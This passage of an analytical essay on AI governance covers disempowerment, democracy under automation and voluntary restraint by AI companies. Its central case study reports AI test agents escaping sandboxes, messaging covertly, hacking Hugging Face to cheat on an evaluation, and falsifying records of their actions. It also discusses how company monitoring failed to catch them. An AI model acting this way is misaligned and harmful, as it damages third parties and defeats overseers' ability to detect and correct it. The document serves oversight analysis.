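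Nobody has to intend this outcome. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision loses business to a firm that lets AI decide faster. The faster firms use their profits to lobby for rules that favour further automation, and young people see less reason to train for jobs that may vanish. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people stay rich but lose influence over what the economy produces and what governments do, and absolute disempowerment when people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

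In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) argues that industrial countries built welfare states to stave off socialist revolution. In his view, once elites no longer need workers or conscripts, they have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a universal basic income. He presents this as an extreme case that is unlikely but becoming more likely.

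Many people compare such a future to today's rentier states, whose governments live on income from oil or another resource and so need their citizens less. The paper *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on AI and argues that governments should enact it before they lose the incentive to look after people. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples of rentier states and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The Saudi government spends a great deal on its citizens but does not let them elect a national legislature. If the comparison holds, people in an automated economy might be comfortable and still have no say in how they are ruled.

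### Why leaders might still court the public

Goldstein and Salib think these fears leave out what democratic politicians have to do to stay in office. They rely on selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues developed. The selectorate is everyone with a role in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support is enough to keep the leader in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is most adults and the winning coalition is roughly half of those who vote. An autocracy may also have a large selectorate, but its winning coalition is small, perhaps a few generals and party bosses.

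The cheapest way for a leader to keep the support of his winning coalition, the people he needs to stay in power, depends on its size. Suppose he has $1 billion to spend. He could give $1 million each to 1,000 supporters, but only $100 each to 10 million. Suppose the same money could instead build a water system worth $300 to every resident. An autocrat who needs only 1,000 supporters does better by paying them, while a democratic leader who needs 10 million does better by building the water system. This reasoning doesn't depend on where the money comes from, so it should still apply if the money comes from taxing AI.

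Voters could redistribute the wealth from AI even if one company owned all of it. The owners would be a tiny share of the voters, so a politician could win easily by promising to tax the company heavily or nationalise it. Carvalho fears that concentrated ownership would give the owners political power, but Goldstein and Salib think it could make redistribution more popular, because almost everybody would gain from it.

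They also reject the comparison with rentier states. The economist Hazem Beblawi, whose analysis they examine, required a rentier state's income to come from abroad, and wrote that even a large internal rent was not enough. In his cases, only a few citizens were needed to produce the income, and the Gulf governments owned the oil. In a democracy that taxes privately owned AI, citizens would own the machines and could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production, just as workers can strike today. Norway has a large oil income, much of it under state control, but its government remains very responsive to voters.

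But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, so it shows that a rich resource need not destroy an established democracy whose police and army are still human. The comparison between owners and strikers is also doubtful, because a government cannot easily force a striking surgeon to operate well but can seize a data centre and run it without the owner. The owners' refusal to pay would restrain the government only if courts could stop the seizure.

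Redistribution would at least address the fear that the economy will stop serving people. Suppose AI earns 95 of every 100 dollars of national income and workers earn 5. If the government takes 60% of the AI income and pays it out to the public, ordinary people receive another 57 dollars and have 62 to spend. Businesses would still want to build homes and grow food for them. Goldstein and Salib add that wages might not collapse. A lawyer may employ a secretary who types more slowly than she does, because her own time is worth more in court. People might find work for the same reason while AI labour is scarce, but not if employing them uses energy or land that AI could use more profitably.

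This works only where the government can tax the AI. A country without a frontier developer would have to tax foreign companies, and Carvalho warns that such companies could punish it by denying it access to systems it depends on. Selectorate theory gives little reason to expect leaders to protect foreigners, because foreigners are outside the selectorate. An American president who had to please American voters could still use superintelligence to dominate the other 95% or so of the world's population.

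### Voters that anyone can copy

Goldstein and Salib concede that giving AIs the vote could break democracy. An AI would be cheap to copy, and its maker could choose its opinions, whereas a child takes years to raise and parents have little control over how the child will vote. If every AI had a vote, people could buy elections by buying computers. In a country with 100 million human voters, anyone who could run slightly more than 100 million obedient copies would win every election.

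Goldstein and Salib suggest several remedies. The law could deny the vote to any AI that serves a particular person, since its vote would only duplicate that person's. For AIs with goals of their own, it could cap their total share of the vote, limit how many copies anyone may make, or require the copies to differ randomly in their politics. It could also require makers to instil basic liberal values in their AIs. Goldstein and Salib think many of these rules should be part of the constitution, so that an ordinary majority could not repeal them.

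Capping AIs' share of the vote does not work well by itself. If AIs have 10% of the votes and all vote together, their candidate wins with just over 44% of the human vote. Random variation among the AIs would help by breaking up the bloc. The simplest remedy is to let only humans vote, as every country does now, although this would be unfair if some AIs turned out to have interests that matter morally. None of these rules would stop an AI from influencing how people vote, and a superintelligence might be extraordinarily persuasive. Giving every citizen a capable AI adviser might offer some protection, as long as no single company controlled them all.

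### Elections when the police and army are AI

Goldstein and Salib's reply is weakest where it assumes that a leader who loses an election has to leave. An election removes a president because soldiers, police and officials start taking orders from someone else. If AI systems that obey the president personally do all of those jobs, losing an election would not remove the president.

Selectorate theory then counts against the conclusion drawn from it. The winning coalition is the group whose support keeps the leader in power. Once the army is automated, that group might be the few people who can change its instructions or switch it off. The leader can keep their support most cheaply by making them rich, and no longer has to provide public goods for everybody else. Elections might continue, as they do in many autocracies, but their outcome would not decide who governs.

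A related argument about revolution has the same weakness. Goldstein and Salib use a model by the economists Acemoglu and Robinson in which the rich fear an uprising. Promising to share their wealth is not enough, because the poor expect them to break the promise when the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, since taking the vote back requires either broad consent or a coup. If AI made revolts hopeless, existing voting rights could still protect people, unless AI also made coups easy. Goldstein and Salib answer that new technology might instead give ordinary citizens powerful weapons, so leaders would have more to fear from them. That would preserve some balance of power, but it would also make catastrophic misuse much more likely.

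An AI army could in principle protect democracy better than a human one. It could obey only the lawfully elected president, refuse orders that a court had forbidden, and be immune to fear and bribery. But somebody has to be able to correct its mistakes, because otherwise any flaw in how it identifies lawful orders would be permanent. If the president alone could retrain it, he could remove the protection. A sensible compromise would be to require the legislature and the courts, as well as the president, to approve any change to the army's instructions. A would-be dictator would then need accomplices in several institutions, roughly as he does now.

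The legislature and the courts would also have to know whether the systems were following those instructions. Fisher proposes giving them AI of their own, so that they can watch an automated executive while humans stay in charge. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives a reason to doubt this is enough. He examines a superintelligence with limited governing authority, and argues that theorists of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled are roughly equal in intelligence. A legislature can supervise a central bank because it can hire people who understand banking. If no human can follow a superintelligence's reasoning, then legislators, judges and journalists all lose the ability to check it at the same time, even though their checks used to be independent.

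Separate AI systems could restore some of that independence, since one might detect a fault that another had missed. This would not work if the army, the courts and the legislature all used the same model, because a single secret loyalty in that model could compromise all three. They would need models from different developers, and preferably some human inspectors with the power to disconnect the models.

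Elections can bind an automated government, but only if people set up the safeguards beforehand. While soldiers and officials are still human, voters can demand limits on automation and a legislature can refuse to pay for an army that answers to one person. Goldstein and Salib's reasoning about incentives is persuasive for this period, but much less so once those jobs are automated. Fisher warns that citizens who wait may have no power left to fix the problem. He also expects strong pressure to automate quickly, because a country that holds back could fall behind China. Legislatures already struggle to keep up with AI, so it is difficult for them to put safeguards in place before the systems arrive.

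### A coup for a good cause

If democracy might not survive, someone could conclude that good people should seize power first. Goldstein and Salib consider such a plan while discussing viatopia, the philosopher William MacAskill's name for a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. In their example, a small group with good morals ends democracy and steers society indefinitely. If the group succeeds, society achieves 50% of the greatest physically possible value, but its chance of success is only 20%. Liberal institutions are certain to achieve 45%, which falls short of the threshold.

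If a failed attempt is worth nothing, the seizure therefore has an expected value of 0.20 × 50% = 10%, against 45% for liberal institutions. This is a good argument against choosing a plan just because it offers some chance of passing a threshold. How strongly it supports democracy depends on the inputs, which are all invented.

| Change to the example | Seizure of power | Liberal institutions |
|---|---|---|
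| None | 10% | 45% |
| The seizure is 90% likely to succeed | 45% | 45% |
| A failed seizure is worth −10%, because it leaves a tyranny | 2% | 45% |
| Liberal institutions achieve only 15% | 10% | 15% |
| They achieve 45% but have only a 20% chance of surviving | 10% | 9% |
| They achieve 15% and have a 60% chance of surviving | 10% | 9% |

Changing the seizure's assumed chance of success makes little practical difference, since few plotters could honestly claim to be 90% sure of succeeding. The assumption that liberal institutions will survive matters much more, and the arguments about coups and disempowerment call it into question. If liberal institutions would achieve 45%, they are the better choice as long as their chance of surviving is above about 22%, but if they would achieve only 15%, that chance has to be above about 67%.

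Even a low chance of survival would not justify a coup, because the example leaves out other strategies. An elected legislature could delay superintelligence until it had built the safeguards. In the last row of the table, a delay that raised the chance of survival from 60% to 80% would raise the value of liberal institutions from 9% to 12%, above the 10% for a seizure. Goldstein and Salib are wary of long pauses, since stopping radical change for 200 years would give up growth that could make the economy more than 350 times larger, but delaying one technology for a few years would give up far less.

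## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Two months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in was still the most serious example of unexpected behaviour his company had seen (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The case shows who finds out when a frontier developer loses control of its agents, how long that takes, and what public authorities can do about it. Because people regained control, it cannot show how institutions would cope with a system that nobody could switch off.

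The test measured how well models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that faced them began looking for ways to cheat. They were not supposed to communicate with each other or reach the internet, but they did both. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents were mostly after information about how the test was scored.

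### Who noticed what, and when

The dates in this table come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Agents in training try to get round their restrictions, leave each other messages and reach the internet | An OpenAI team sees some of this in late May |
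| 26–27 June | Agents take over a shared service inside OpenAI | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert, but staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The service fails under the agents' heavy use | OpenAI gets a second alert, takes the service offline and blocks the routes it knows about |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes the tests and agents reach the internet again | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days |
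| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it | The public |
| 19–20 July | Agents gain control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI, which finds the link to Hugging Face the next day |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs | The public |

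Hugging Face found the attack with monitoring software that uses AI to pick out suspicious activity. It then used other AI systems to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help, because their safeguards could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. The company's response supports the case for resilience, since a well-prepared target caught and expelled AI agents that their own developer had lost track of. But safeguards meant to prevent hacking slowed the victim, while the attacking agents ran without them.

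OpenAI was much slower. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Its statement of 21 July said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but this gives OpenAI too much credit. According to the later technical report, the alert of 19 July concerned separate activity on OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the FBI knew of the attack before OpenAI noticed it. The link would probably have come out anyway, because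 Hugging Face's own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server.

The alert of 27 June is harder to excuse. Two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff knew that agents in this test were sending each other messages and probing the internal network, but the person on call advised that there was no need to stop. After the second alert, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests within two days. The managers in charge of incident response did not yet know about the messages or understand why they mattered. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it could have acted earlier on some of these signals. Its monitoring worked, but people misjudged the results. An embedded evaluator might have judged them better, but only with access to the alerts and enough authority to be taken seriously.

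### An investigation on the company's terms

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, that roughly 1,200 joined an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway, and at least one refused.

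The investigators took no payment, apart from free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove any unpublished information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They also admit they worried that the report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry affected some of their drafting decisions. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

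The most important limit is that they were not asked to study OpenAI's own investigation, its planned corrections, or the incidents during training in May. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but has to rely mostly on OpenAI to explain why it missed the warnings. OpenAI did hire the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike did so as an adviser to OpenAI's lawyers.

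After an American plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board can investigate without the airline's permission, and the airline cannot edit the board's report. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted a law giving investigators similar access to AI companies after any sufficiently severe incident. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

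### The Medicare case and other breaches

On 18 June, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models gained access to systems of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the breach in August, told the Australian government on 10 September and faced a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. The government learned of the breach 84 days after it happened, and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI did.

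The two cases involved the same company in the same summer, and much of the difference between them came from the victim. Hugging Face, a technology company with its own AI-based monitoring, caught the intruders itself. In the Australian Medicare case, the victim apparently had to hear from the developer, which took twelve weeks instead of days. Most hospitals, councils and small firms are presumably worse at detecting intrusions than Hugging Face, so the Medicare case is probably a better guide to how long they would wait to find out.

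Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed breaches by their systems. In October, Anthropic's models tried to get into several government sites, and one sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Not all of these incidents caused harm, but they make it hard to attribute the July attack to one company's bad luck.

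Governments knew that such attacks were becoming possible. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests models, found that systems such as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, were increasingly able to sustain long cyber operations with many steps. OpenAI cited this result in its statement of 21 July. But these tests measured capability, and no public body was monitoring what a company's agents were doing.

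### What public bodies did

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Criminal law fits the case poorly because the main American anti-hacking statute generally requires someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anyone outside the test.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, has the broadest inquiry. It had taken early steps before OpenAI's July disclosure, according to a person quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The agency confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, and in mid-October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and marketing. The FTC is relying on a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can act without a new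 AI law from Congress. But the ban was written to protect customers, and it is hard to apply to carelessness in a private experiment unless the company misled the public or consumers were likely to be harmed. For a first violation, the FTC can usually order a company to change its conduct but cannot fine it. When the agency confirmed the inquiry, it did not say whether it had found any violation.

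The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that AI companies should answer for the harm their products cause, and that nobody blames a tool for doing what someone told it to do. The principle is sensible, but nobody had told the tool to break in, so a regulator would have to fault OpenAI for how it set up and supervised the test.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened a probe of OpenAI on 10 September, and senators from both parties separately sent the company questions. Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Hawley called the decisions of the company's leaders "reckless" and cited recent warnings that AI could threaten human existence. A senator's inquiry can publicise facts and build support for a law, but it cannot require a company to test its models differently.

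State attorneys general, who enforce consumer law in their own states, went further. In August a coalition of 15 states wrote to OpenAI demanding an explanation (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama's attorney general then announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). California sent its own subpoena in October and sued on 16 November. No court has yet decided the case.

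According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 cases public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports these figures and points out that they do not mean 80 successful attacks. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state also alleges OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the attorney general and that every major laboratory faces the same problem.

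### Whether the system worked

An optimist could say that ordinary institutions did their job. Hugging Face caught the intruders and told the public within a week. The agents downloaded private code and some internal data, but Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets its users rely on. The day after OpenAI found that the agents were its own, it admitted responsibility, despite the embarrassment. By the end of July it had shut down the research model behind most of the attack, and it later paused some training. Nobody had to design this response in advance, and no agency needed emergency powers. OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, so at least one remedy already existed.

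The corrections seem to have improved detection. On 20 September another agent escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot, and California's complaint says that OpenAI detected this within minutes. In May and June, similar behaviour had gone on for weeks. But the complaint also says that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for two hours until human reviewers stepped in. The delay did little harm here, but it could do more if the agents were more capable or had a more harmful goal.

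Pessimists can argue that too much of this depended on luck and goodwill. Hugging Face happened to be good at security. The agents were trying to pass a test, so they had little reason to destroy anything. Their activity fell sharply on 12 July, a week before OpenAI knew anything was wrong. Many of their runs ended that day, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine. OpenAI could also have refused to let outside investigators in.

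The optimist is mostly right about what happened after 16 July. Once the attack was public, the press, rival experts, officials and OpenAI's fear for its reputation all pushed towards correction. The pessimist is mostly right about the period before, when everything depended on staff at a single company, who had two months of warnings and misread them. Relying on a company's staff until an attack becomes public, and on outside pressure afterwards, is tolerable only if the first disaster is small enough for society to learn from.

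Later failures may also be harder to discover. The agents extensively researched how to falsify records of their actions, and roughly 7% of the transcripts investigators evaluated contained small falsified passages. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. That may be too pessimistic, since more incidents have come to light. But investigators reconstructed this attack largely from what the agents had written down, and more capable agents might leave a less truthful record.

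Judged by the five tests, oversight did badly on notice, because no regulator knew of the danger until a company disclosed it. A duty to report incidents would help only if the developer recognised what it was seeing. Oversight also failed to stop the danger before harm occurred. OpenAI had the power to end the tests in June and did not use it, and no public body was in a position to end them. Oversight's reach was partial, since American authorities could demand documents from OpenAI and Anthropic but would have had much less power over a foreign developer, and Australia depended on a foreign company to tell it about a breach of its own systems. The companies did well on pace, with Hugging Face responding within days, but the authorities did poorly. Alabama's subpoena came 34 days after OpenAI's admission, and California's lawsuit came 118 days after it. The authorities did best on restraint,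 because they used existing powers that OpenAI can contest in court.

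## Voluntary restraint by AI companies

When a developer's experiment starts to go wrong, its own staff are often the only people who can stop it. A developer can also slow down before anything goes wrong, as Anthropic did in 2026 though no law required it. A company might do this to protect its reputation, because its leaders fear what they are building, or because its employees threaten to leave. But its rivals gain ground whenever it slows down.

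### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic used to promise in its safety policy that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It withdrew that promise in February 2026 and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for limits on AI, blames the companies for the race they now use as an excuse. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* quotes him as saying that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

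A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) used illustrative numbers to make a serious argument for the change. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60% if someone else does. Stopping alone would then make a bad outcome more likely, so even a company that takes the remaining 20% very seriously has reason to continue. But every developer can believe that it is the careful one, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

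Making the pledge depend on a lead also limits how long a pause can last. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the leader would have to pause for a few months at most. Two companies that were level would not have to pause at all, though this is when they have the strongest reason to cut corners.

In June, Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development. That week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments must set the rules and that companies should not do so alone (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Neither company stopped developing AI. According to a timeline by The Next Web, Anthropic filed confidential papers for a stock-market listing, called for a coordinated slowdown and released its powerful Claude Fable 5 model within nine days.

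### Pressure from staff and customers

In July, employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter was not binding, but it gave people at rival companies a shared demand, and executives soon adopted its language. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) calls "pacing" the more anodyne term, since it doesn't commit anyone to stopping.

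The pressure grew in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with people's lives. Other former researchers issued warnings that spread widely online. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Sam Altman then told OpenAI's staff he was open to a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. It is hard to know how much conscience motivated him, because OpenAI had less to lose by slowing down when it was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro service.

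Staff have influence because good researchers are scarce and can easily move. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that when recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise the practice anyway. The mechanism also probably works best for practices that are easy to copy, since a rival can publish a risk report much more easily than it can give up six weeks of training.

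Customers sometimes reward a principled stand as well. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts after the company refused demands from the Pentagon. But those customers were responding to a public dispute that was easy to follow, and they could not have known whether Anthropic's next model had adequate safeguards.

### What the companies stopped, and for how long

| Measure in 2026 | Trigger | Length | What continued |
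|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, but longer for its largest planned run | Sales of released models |
| Anthropic pauses some training (summer) | Two incidents reported in late July | Several weeks | Sales of released models |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models (September) | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot | No end date announced at the start | Work on less capable models |
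| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | Indefinite | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models (autumn) | Weak safeguards against misuse | Until the safeguards improve | Sales of released models |
| Anthropic delays pretraining (November) | No incident | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |
| Anthropic waits before using a new model to build others (November) | Concern about recursive self-improvement | 14 days for each model | Safety and security research |

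All three training pauses before November followed an incident, so they limited further harm but came too late to prevent the initial harm. Anthropic's pause was fairly thorough. Axios reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set criteria before returning. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, says the company disclosed the pause only in the week of the article, several weeks after the pause began. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

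The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging, because OpenAI found the problem before the public could use the model. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns. However, a model can do harm before release, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, so keeping it from customers removes only part of the risk.

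Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model from November to January is the best example of a company acting before an accident. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. Anthropic delayed it to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved from capability work to safety and security, and that more than 100 others, including some of the most senior, were following. Amodei says he will extend the delay if progress by January is not good enough.

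Six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, but it is small compared with the recent acceleration. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had become about 1.9 times as fast. If the company stopped all research for six weeks of every year, progress would still be roughly 1.7 times as fast (1.9 × 46/52). The real loss is smaller. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Amodei concedes smaller-scale research will make up some of it.

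The 14-day wait also has a modest effect. If each new model makes research 20% faster than the last, researchers who keep using the old model for 14 days lose just under three days of work. They would lose 12 to 18 days under the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require. If a new model doubled the speed of research, they would lose 14 days in a 14-day wait, so the rule slows a company most when the jump is largest. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it, but Anthropic decides which models "advance the frontier" and are therefore subject to it.

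Outsiders can check whether a model is on sale much more easily than whether a company is training one. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one training run and planned to spend those weeks on later stages anyway. Someone replied that a whistleblower would expose a fake pause. That is plausible for a pause involving hundreds of people, but less so for a quiet exception to the 14-day rule. METR's staff inside Anthropic might notice either one.

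### The stock market and the models that kept coming

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised about $81 billion, the largest in history. The company was worth $2 trillion on the first day and later settled at about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei announced the delay eleven days after the listing, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% that day.

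It is hard to tell from one day's price why investors bought. They may have thought the delay was too short to matter, or that a reputation for caution would help with customers and governments. It would be a harder test if Anthropic had to withdraw a profitable model just before reporting its quarterly results. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may weigh a public purpose against profit, which protects them if they choose caution but does not require it.

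Companies kept releasing new models throughout. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the month it had been due to begin the delayed pretraining. On 29 November Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. The next day Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to build others. If Google does not do the same, Anthropic's rule slows Anthropic but does little to slow the feedback loop across the industry.

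### Evaluators inside the company

In his first essay on pacing, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Nolan (2026) reported the same day, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, that Anthropic had committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that "Dario is right".

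Anthropic carried out much of this promise within five weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has begun to give a METR team employee-like access and wants to close the gap between what it and outsiders understand about its systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can insist on narrow redactions, which METR can publicly challenge without revealing the redacted material.

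Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower investigations and needs approval to publish. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. thezvi concludes that the original promise was not entirely fulfilled in practice.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. But Anthropic chose METR and could end the arrangement, whereas a bank can neither choose nor dismiss its supervisors. Even so, METR was independent enough to publish its November findings on Anthropic's acceleration, which a regulator would otherwise have struggled to learn about.

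### OpenAI's proposed ceiling

A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an OpenAI statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate, starting with evidence that people can still monitor what its models are doing. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

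OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about 10, and better models have lower perplexity. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and do not reflect gains from letting a model reason step by step. A developer could therefore stay below a threshold while its systems became much more capable. OpenAI has published its own figures over time, but it calculates them with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

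The statement announced no new pause. It does not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play, and Altman called it "a high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, but without an agreed threshold, nobody could tell when it had broken that promise.

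### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Brockman, Amodei and Musk, as Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists them. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces the four main clauses. Each company agrees to:

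1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not break into systems in unintended ways;
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problem;
3. work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls operate as intended;
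4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive reports from the internal team and the auditors, and to see that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agree to meet to write common standards and accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint a common auditor or specify a method of testing. Nothing happens to a company that breaks the agreement, which Trump called "morally binding".

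Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor quoted by Nautilus, objects that the companies may define safety for themselves. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist, notes that the text does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls". Gary Marcus complains that it omits the pacing that the companies had advocated two weeks earlier.

The outside audit also tests only whether controls work as the company intended, and the company may have set out to do too little. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert before the attack on Hugging Face, but staff misjudged it. An auditor who checked only whether the monitoring raised alerts would have passed the system. The board committee might have helped more if someone had told it about the alert.

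Anthropic cites the Accord when it explains its arrangement with METR, so at least one signatory has acted on the clause about outside evaluators. The signatories seem to have made less progress on the common standards. Two months after Brockman signed, he and Altman wrote that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

### How far this restraint can be trusted

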